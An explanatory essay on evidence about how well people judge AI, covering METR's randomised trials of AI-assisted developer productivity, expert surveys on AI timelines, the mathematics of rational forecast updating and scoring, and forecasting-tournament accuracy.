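The best-known evidence that people overrate AI comes from a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who work on large, publicly available software projects and had an average of five years' experience with their own project. The programmers listed real tasks they needed to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's models of the time.

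They finished 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average. The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered them money for accurate predictions.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
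| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown was wide, from 2% to 39%. Even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% time saving that developers thought they had made.

The developers thought AI saved them time on average when it slowed them down, but they were fairly good judges of their work in general. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They also had some sense of where AI helps, since it didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time.

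The developers could easily have missed this. None of them did the same task both with and without AI, so they couldn't compare the times directly. Each had about 15 tasks of very different lengths, too few to notice a difference of a fifth. Screen recordings show that, with AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. Some said this took less effort, which may have made the time feel shorter.

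The forecasts can also be explained without motive. Earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers 21% to 56% faster, mostly on simpler, artificial tasks, so optimism was a reasonable starting point. The economists had no favourite coding tool to defend and could earn money by being right, yet their forecasts were further off than the developers' and almost exactly as far off as those of the machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies. The developers earned $150 an hour regardless of how fast they worked or what they said about AI. Some may still have wanted their tools to be good, but the trial didn't vary what they wanted, so it can't show that this affected their answers.

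People don't always overestimate how much AI helps them. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) describes an earlier study of GitHub Copilot, another AI coding assistant, in which participants underestimated how much it had helped. If developers simply wanted to believe in their tools, we would expect them to overestimate the help in both studies.

Sceptics can also overgeneralise from the slowdown. Becker and colleagues warn that their result doesn't show that AI slows down most programmers, or that later models would slow down the ones they studied. These developers worked on old projects that averaged over a million lines of code and that they knew extremely well, so AI had less to offer them than it would have had to offer a newcomer.

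### What happened when METR tried again

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, suggested that AI made developers faster, unlike those of the first trial. The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

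METR thinks the real gain was probably larger and calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much larger. By then many developers didn't want to work without AI, and some refused to take part for that reason. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. So the trial was missing many of the people and tasks that AI might have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse.

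Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran AI agents in the background while doing something else, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to estimate how much the missing tasks and developers might matter. It started from an overall time saving of about 6% and reached 20% by using assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, so the 20% figure is a useful upper scenario rather than a measurement.

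At least one review still reports the slowdown despite later evidence against it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, says that the second trial left the estimate for the original developers essentially unchanged, but the estimate went from 19% more time to 18% less. The reviewer may just have missed a minus sign, which is another reason not to infer a motive from a mistake.

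### Can we trust people who say AI has made them faster?

The first trial is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them. But the 19% figure also relies on self-reports, because developers recorded how long each task took them. People can usually report how long they spent on something, but they struggle to estimate how long it would have taken without AI. Claims about productivity depend on that estimate.

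METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR prefers to ask about value because answers about speed can be misleading even when they are honest.

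Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. She spends 36 of them on her usual work, at her usual speed, and the other four using AI to build charts that would have taken her 40 hours by hand. Without AI, the same output would have taken 76 hours, so she can truthfully say she is 1.9 times as fast. But she would never have spent 40 hours on those charts, and she now does 10% less of her usual work, which matters most.

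METR doubts even the answers about value. It looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the work of only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans towards the explanation that they knew about the first trial and corrected their estimates, but allows that they may have corrected too much. The staff may also have wanted their employer's best-known finding to hold up.

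The same doubts apply to what AI companies say about their own staff. Anthropic's assessments of its models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 relied on surveys of fewer than 20 people, and its assessment of Mythos used a poll of 130 people on the company's Slack. METR guesses that employees answering such questions think about the tasks they now do with AI, as the researcher with the charts does, and so overstate the gain. It recommends asking about value, and asking managers or people who study productivity instead of the employees.

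Anthropic has also reported that its engineers now complete more code changes per day. As *Vibe Coding* points out, this measures volume, not productivity. The same review cites records from 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted, but review time and the number of bugs grew several times faster. A programmer can honestly feel faster while making more work for her colleagues. Anthropic's employees have a financial interest in believing in Claude, but their estimates could be too high even if they had none.

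*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review, found a similar gap across research on coding assistants. The gains look strongest when researchers ask people what they perceived, while objective measures give many more neutral and negative results. Survey wording may explain some of the gap. If a survey asks people whether they agree that AI made them more productive, someone who was slowed down by AI can only disagree, and researchers may count that as no effect.

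### Changing what people have at stake

None of these studies changed how much people stood to gain or lose from capable AI and then measured how capable they thought it was. Researchers could test this by promising half the participants a bonus if a model passes a test and the other half a bonus if it fails, then paying everyone for accurate predictions of the result. The bonuses would have to be large enough to matter to participants but too small for them to hedge with their predictions.

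The closest experiment varied a career incentive but measured how much people used AI, not what they thought of it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator would help decide who got a second job at twice the pay. Some workers knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the evaluator would also see how often they changed an answer to match the AI's.

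Workers switched to the AI's answer 30.5% of the time when this was private and 26.2% when the evaluator could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, even though they knew the evaluator had been told to judge them on expected accuracy. They seem to have feared that relying on AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement.

The workers had some reason to worry about how using AI would look. When Almog rehired workers and asked them to rate one another, they marked people down for following the AI, although their own pay depended on picking an accurate partner. Three extra uses of the AI's advice lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. Almog describes the experiment as the first causal evidence that concern for one's image affects the use of AI at work, which suggests that experiments on motive in this area are still scarce. A professional who avoids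 AI, or plays down how much she uses it, may therefore think better of it than she lets on.

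## How has expert opinion been measured, and how has it moved?

Experts may not say in public what they think of AI, because they have reputations to protect. Surveys partly avoid this problem, since respondents have no audience to impress. They also reach thousands of researchers who never give interviews. In the longest-running series of surveys, researchers first gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outdo people at everything by 2061. Eight years later, they gave the same chance for 2042. Rewording the question changes the estimated date by much more than those 19 years.

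### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The main question is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, not when it will be adopted. AI Impacts defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

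The first two surveys went to recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). The later surveys covered six venues. This change probably didn't affect the results much, because *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) found that authors from the new venues held similar opinions to the others. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

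| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance that machines can do all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates and response rate for 2024 come from Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian news site that summarised the paper. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 were left after it removed those from people it had invited by mistake.

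Published accounts give the 2022 survey's forecast for HLMI as either 2059 or 2060. Grace and colleagues write 2060, but they also say the 2022 respondents put HLMI 37 years away, which makes it 2059, the date in Portfolio's account. The survey ran from June to August, so both dates may come from rounding an estimate of slightly more than 37 years. The table uses 2059 because it fits the 37-year interval, but the difference is too small to matter.

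A response rate of 10% or 15% leaves plenty of room for bias. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have leaned towards an alarmist view. Grace replies in *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", that AI Impacts paid people to take part, and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar outcome, the same as everyone else.

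That is a good reply to the charge of alarmism, but it doesn't show that the dates are unbiased. Two gaps in the sample probably make the dates too late. People with a first degree from Asia expect HLMI sooner, and in 2023 they were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher. Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. On the other hand, some people who think such questions are silly may have ignored the invitation. Grace knows of a few people who stayed away because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people could be about a tenth of those who didn't respond, though she thinks that unlikely.

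### Why "every task" comes 56 years before "every job"

AI Impacts also asked a random subset of respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents have always put this date much later than the date when machines could do every task. The gap was 56 years in 2024, 69 in 2023 and more than a century in 2022. Yet an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

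Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. One difference is that AI Impacts told people to assume no major disruption to science only when it asked about HLMI. Another is that people asked about occupations had to start by giving dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and by thinking of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general.

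*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), offers a different explanation. It says the date for occupations is later because that milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts told respondents to both questions to think about feasibility, not adoption. Some may have ignored the instruction, but the definitions don't explain the gap.

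Because of the gap, enthusiasts and sceptics can each accurately quote a figure that supports their view. Enthusiasts can say that AI researchers give an even chance of machines outdoing us at everything by 2042, while sceptics can say that the same group doesn't give an even chance of machines doing all our jobs until the end of the century. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that people have reported the earlier date far more widely. He recommends merging the two sets of answers so that people have fewer figures to choose from.

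### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varies the form of the question. It asks half the respondents how many years it will take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asks the other half how likely HLMI is to be feasible within three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years.

In 2023, the group asked for years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the group asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Consistent people would give the same forecast either way. The raw answers reported by Adamczewski show the same gap. When AI Impacts asked people when HLMI would have a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years. Others, asked for the chance within 20 years, gave a median of 30%, and the median reached 50% only at 40 years. The difference was larger for occupations. People asked for years gave a median of 70 years for a 50% chance, while those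 asked for probabilities gave a median chance of only 10% within 50 years.

The effect was in the same direction in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Asking people when an event will be 90% likely may suggest to them that it will happen eventually, whereas people asked for its probability by a given year can answer with a low number. AI Impacts combines both groups' answers in its headline dates.

Changing the form of a question can double the time respondents predict, even when they have no reason to prefer either answer, so it is hard to accuse a researcher of choosing a date because he likes it.

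### Turning the answers into one date

Each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities, so AI Impacts estimates the respondent's probabilities for all other years by fitting a gamma distribution, a standard type of curve, to the three points. It then averages all the respondents' probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year when this average reaches 50%.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski gives the example of a respondent who put the probability at 90% within 150 years but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. Despite large errors like this one, the combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through every point.

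The method of averaging matters much more. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by some year at 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The mean is about 32%, but the median is 5%. Adamczewski took medians and merged the questions about tasks and occupations, and the combined forecast reached 50% in 2073, whereas AI Impacts had reported 2047 for HLMI from the same survey. He doesn't claim that the median is the right choice, and his confidence that it is an improvement is "very low".

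No single average describes the respondents very well. For 2080 and 2100, many put the chance that machines can do all occupations near zero and many others put it near certainty, so an average of about 50% would describe a view few of them hold. The spread of answers shows the disagreement among experts better than a headline date does. For his merged question, Adamczewski calculates that a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%.

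### A panel that answers every month

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began monthly surveys of a standing panel known as LEAP, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have a measured record of accurate forecasts, usually on geopolitical questions.

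The panel's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, covered AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a demanding definition. AGI must be a system that people can buy and that costs no more than five times as much to run as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. A system that beat nearly all lawyers and programmers but was worse than good air traffic controllers wouldn't qualify.

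The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047. People often quote the 2050 date without the condition. If AGI has an 80% chance of existing before 2100, and half of that probability falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. Experts put three-quarters of the conditional probability before 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are rough because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly.

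The institute also asked whether more than half of the LEAP panel would agree that AGI existed, rather than asking directly whether it would exist. A panelist who thinks his colleagues will be slow to admit that AGI exists should therefore give a later date than the one when he expects it to arrive.

The same kind of wording caused an error in 2025. The institute had asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the state of AI most closely resembled a "rapid" progress scenario. The average expert said 23%, and the institute's report presented this as the probability of the scenario. After critics objected, the institute changed the sentence to say that experts expect 23% of panelists to choose that scenario. A comment under the Effective Altruism Forum post *Introducing LEAP* records the correction and credits a blogger called titotal with an important part in it.

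These are very different claims. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 23% chance that every panelist will call AI progress rapid, and a 77% chance that none will. Another is sure that AI will end up between the moderate and rapid scenarios, and that 23% of panelists will find rapid closer. Both will answer 23%, but the second thinks there is almost no chance that most of the panel will choose rapid. The error made experts seem to have given a probability that they hadn't, so either side could have misused it.

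### Do other groups of experts agree?

Survey results depend heavily on whom researchers ask. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half the staff think AI could do at least four-fifths of their current job by then, but only 5% of American workers think the same about theirs. Anthropic's staff know its models unusually well, many probably joined because they already expected fast progress, and their shares will be worth more if they are right. Comparing them with the public doesn't show how much each of these factors affects their answers.

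University researchers have often been more doubtful. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. About 76% of those who answered a question on AGI thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it.

The 76% that sceptics cite doesn't measure when respondents expect AGI. Someone can think that AGI needs a new idea and expect that idea next year. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague, since respondents may disagree about whether it includes a new way of training the same kind of model. A Cybernews poll from October 2026 shows how these views can coexist. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52% of the 103 researchers polled said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough,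 while 22% said it already exists and another 24% expected it within two years. Cybernews defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is much easier to meet than LEAP's definition. The percentages are only rough because there were so few respondents.

Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and can revise them at any time, has given earlier dates than the AI Impacts surveys. Its weaker definition of AGI involves a few specific tests, while its stronger one also requires, for example, that a robot assemble a model car. Sarma and colleagues say that forecasts under both definitions had fallen from 50 years away to five years from 2025, or about 2030. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed a median of August 2028 for the weaker definition and October 2032 for the stronger one. The date for the stronger definition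 had therefore moved about two years later, though the real change may be smaller because the figure from Sarma and colleagues is rounded.

### The same people, nine months apart

AI Impacts surveys a new set of respondents each time, so its forecast dates could move even if nobody changed their mind. The field has grown quickly, and newcomers may expect more from AI than the people who were publishing in 2016. LEAP can rule this out by surveying the same people again.

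In its first survey, in the summer of 2025, the institute asked panelists how important AI would be by 2040, using forecaster Nate Silver's scale for comparing technologies. Level 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, and level 9 is the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture. Panelists divided 100% among the levels, so the institute could calculate the average level each person expected.

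The institute repeated the question nine months later, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. The level that superforecasters most often chose as most likely moved from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century."

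Of the 264 panelists who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer. After the same nine months of news, 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than a point, meaning they had become much more impressed by AI, and 11% (about 29 people) fell by more than a point, meaning they had become much less impressed. Most of this disagreement doesn't show in the averages. The institute's post doesn't give a margin of error for the changes, and the panelists who answered both times may differ from those who dropped out.

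### Can a forecaster know which way she will move?

People who follow AI often say that experts always revise their forecasts in the same direction. If that direction were predictable, the experts would be making a mistake, because an honest forecaster shouldn't expect her probability to rise or fall, on average.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will reach some milestone by the end of 2028. A test result is due next month. A good result would move her to 60%, and a bad one would move her to 15%. Her three figures make sense together only if she thinks a good result has a one-in-three chance:

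⅓ × 60% + ⅔ × 15% = 30%

If she thought the two results equally likely, her average forecast next month would be 37.5%, so she should forecast 37.5% now.

The rule concerns the average change, not the most likely one. This forecaster will probably move down, since a bad result is twice as likely as a good one, but a bad result would move her only half as far as a good one would. An honest person can often be fairly sure which way her next revision will go, as long as a larger revision in the other direction is possible.

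The rule applies to the probability that something happens by a fixed date, and median dates don't follow it exactly. Someone who thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and who learns nothing new, will always have a median date 13 or 14 years away, so that date moves a year later every year until AGI arrives. This effect could explain part of the Metaculus shift from 2030 to 2032. The forecast went from about five years away to a little over six, a smaller change than the dates suggest.

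### Comparing movement with uncertainty

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this principle into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). Honest forecasters may change their minds a lot, but on average they must become more certain as they do. Someone whose forecasts keep jumping around without getting closer to 0% or 100% is probably overreacting to news.

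To run the test, we measure movement by squaring each change in a forecaster's probability and adding up the squares. If her probability is p, we measure her uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For an honest forecaster whose starting probabilities are right on average:

average movement = average uncertainty at the start − average uncertainty at the end

The forecaster waiting for the test result starts with an uncertainty of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The table shows what may happen next.

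| Result | Chance | New probability | Movement | Uncertainty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | ⅓ | 60% | 0.0900 | 0.2400 |
| Bad | ⅔ | 15% | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |
| Average | | 30% | 0.0450 | 0.1650 |

On average, her uncertainty falls from 0.21 to 0.165, a reduction of 0.045, which exactly equals her average movement. After a good result she is less certain than before, so one revision can't show that anyone is reasoning badly. The test needs many forecasts, preferably on unrelated questions.

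A forecaster who goes from 50% to 80%, then to 30%, and then to 100% when the event happens has a movement of 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.83, but she had only 0.25 of uncertainty to remove. If she does this on question after question, she is overreacting.

The test is attractive for a dispute like this one because the tester doesn't need to know what evidence the forecaster saw or how strong it was. For example, the tester doesn't have to decide whether METR's report on Anthropic deserved a likelihood ratio of 3 or 1.2.

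But the test is poor at detecting people who always revise in the same direction, such as a doubter who raises his probability ten points at a time until the event happens.

| Part of the climb | Movement | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 50% | 0.04 | −0.16 |
| From 50% to 100% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| From 10% to 100% | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The forecaster moves too much on the way to 50%, because he is becoming less certain, and too little after that. The two errors cancel, so he gets a perfect score over the whole climb even though all nine revisions went the same way. To detect this habit of revising in one direction, a tester should average a forecaster's upward and downward revisions over many questions and check whether the result is close to zero.

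Even then, testers could find that a group was too slow to revise its forecasts, but the result wouldn't show why. People whose wishes keep their probabilities too low will tend to revise upwards as the facts come in, and so will people who started too low for other reasons. Testers would need other evidence to tell them apart.

Nobody can run the test on LEAP's published averages either, because it requires each panelist's own probabilities at both dates. The average among experts rose by only 0.20, even though a quarter of the matched panelists moved by more than a point. Testers would also need questions with deadlines earlier than 2040 to check the forecasts against what happened.

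### What do repeated shifts show?

The HLMI date has moved earlier in every AI Impacts survey since the first, which suggests that earlier respondents were too cautious, at least judged by what researchers believe now. But this evidence is weaker than the thousands of answers make it seem, because researchers saw the same events between surveys, including the launch of ChatGPT, so their revisions aren't independent. There have been only three shifts, and the first moved the date by just two years. If each shift were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

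Other answers in the same series moved later, so the claim that experts only ever bring their dates forward depends on which questions are counted. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for automating all occupations moved 28 years later. Grace and colleagues report that, of 18 tasks AI Impacts asked about in 2016, predictions for 15 had moved later in the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

The shift from 2022 to 2023 is the hardest to interpret. Predictions for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved earlier by an average of only one year, while the predicted date for HLMI moved earlier by 12 or 13 years and the date for automating all occupations by 48. Progress on language models may have persuaded researchers that the distant, difficult tasks were closer than they had thought, or a year of headlines and open letters may have influenced them more than the evidence did. The survey data can't show whether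 the 2022 answers reflected denial or the 2023 answers reflected hype.

Sarma and colleagues find the trend more convincing because three methods they call independent (surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power) have all moved towards earlier dates. The calculations differ, but the people who make them follow the same news and read one another's forecasts, so a shared mistake could shift the results of all three.

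The date moved from 2047 to 2042 in a year, but this doesn't show that the true date is earlier still. That conclusion assumes that the researchers in the 2024 survey reacted too slowly to what they knew. They may have, but they may also have reacted fully or too much, and we can't tell which from the direction of their past revisions. Their answers are now almost two years old, however, and there is plenty of newer evidence that could justify a different date.

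## How accurate have forecasting tournaments and panels been?

Comparing old forecasts with outcomes is a better test of forecasters than tracking how their predicted dates change. Since 2019, several groups have made predictions about AI that anyone can now check. Most expected AI to score lower on benchmarks than it did. But they often overestimated other technologies, and even other measures of AI, which is hard to explain as denial.

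### Scoring a forecast

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. A forecaster gives an event a probability p. The outcome, o, is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who is always certain and always right scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

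log score = average of ln(probability of the actual outcome)

The best possible log score is 0, and worse forecasts have more negative scores. Log and Brier scores differ most when a forecaster is confidently wrong. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are fairly close, at 0.81 and 0.98, but their log scores are −2.3 and −4.6. The difference of 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10, because the first forecaster gave the event ten times the probability that the second did. Added up over many questions, these differences give the logarithm of the overall likelihood ratio, which measures how far the results should move an observer towards trusting one forecaster over the other.

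Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by giving the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a Brier score of 0.21 if she forecasts 70%, but 0.25 if she forecasts 90%.

The Brier score also combines two different skills:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate these, we group forecasts by their stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between how often each group's events happened and how often events happened overall, so it is high when a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

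The table shows three people who forecast the same 100 events, half of which happen. The second and third each give 50 events a 90% chance and the other 50 a 10% chance.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 50% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 90% or 10%, right 90% of the time | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Says 90% or 10%, right 80% of the time | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

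The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the third forecaster's predictions are much more useful, even though she is overconfident, because the first's are uninformative. Similarly, a pundit who says every claim about AI could go either way may have an excellent calibration record if about half the claims come true.

### How many forecasts does it take?

Suppose we want to detect the overconfidence of a forecaster who always says 90% but is right only 80% of the time. If she were well calibrated, the standard error of her success rate over n independent forecasts, which measures how far luck would typically move it, would be:

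√(0.9 × 0.1 / n) = 0.3 / √n

Statisticians usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they rule out luck. Her gap is 0.1, so we need 0.6 / √n = 0.1, which gives n = 36. Over 36 forecasts, a calibrated forecaster would average about 32 correct, and she would average about 29.

Even 36 forecasts is a bare minimum, because luck also affects her score. A test of that size would catch her only about half the time, and catching her four times in five would take about 85 forecasts. The forecasts must also be independent. Ten predictions about what the next AI model will do provide much less evidence than ten independent ones, because one strong or weak release could settle them all.

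People who want to improve their calibration often practise by answering ten factual questions, such as the length of a river or the year of a battle, with ranges they are 90% sure contain the answers. About nine of the ten ranges should contain the answers, but most beginners give ranges that are much too narrow. A single round is weak evidence of calibration, since a perfectly calibrated person will get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time. People can also cheat their way to nine out of ten by giving nine absurdly wide ranges and one that can't be right.

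A quiz about rivers gives quick feedback on settled facts, so being good at it may not make someone good at forecasting AI. The same doubt applies to superforecasters. Sarma and colleagues note that a tournament sponsored between 2011 and 2015 by IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, showed that scoring forecasts can identify people who forecast much better than others. But superforecasters became known mainly for forecasting geopolitics, and in 2022 they had to forecast AI alongside people who studied it.

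### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which later set up the LEAP panel, brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half were superforecasters and half were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then superforecasters and experts discussed the questions in separate groups. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the next stage, in which the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second debate.

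By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred. Three were scores on benchmarks: MATH, a set of math contest problems; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level; and QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

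| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI. The experts gave these results an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters gave them about 10%. The ratios in the last column are likelihood ratios for the claim that the experts understood AI progress better than the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios:

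2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 × 3.74 ≈ 65

Somebody who began with no idea which group to trust on AI would then be more than 98% sure that it was the experts.

But the results weren't independent, because all four depended heavily on how fast language models improved. Someone who learned in 2023 that models had become much better at contest mathematics should already have expected more of them at the Olympiad. In the extreme case, either all four results would have happened or none would. The first would then have determined the other three, and all four together would count as a single ratio of between about 2 and 4. A ratio of 3 would make our observer only 75% sure that the experts were the better guides.

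The true weight is between that and 65 to 1, probably much closer to the low end. To calculate it, we would need each group's probability that all four results would happen, which we can't work out from the separate probabilities.

### The experts' advantage disappears

Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

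The forecasts about climate technology help explain how experts could do better on AI without doing better overall.

| In 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both groups expected far too much progress on the two climate questions, and the experts were further off on both. The experts had also expected more change than the superforecasters on AI, but AI moved quickly, so their forecasts there were more accurate. An observer who saw only the AI questions might have concluded that the superforecasters were in denial, while one who saw only the climate questions might have concluded that the experts had fallen for hype.

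Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the existing trend, did better than most individual forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. However, the no-change rule would have done very badly on all four AI results in the table.

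The institute also examined whether people who forecast well in the short run hold particular views about the long run. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Because there were at most 38 answers to score, luck could have hidden a modest link, but these results don't support any claim that better forecasters are more or less afraid of AI.

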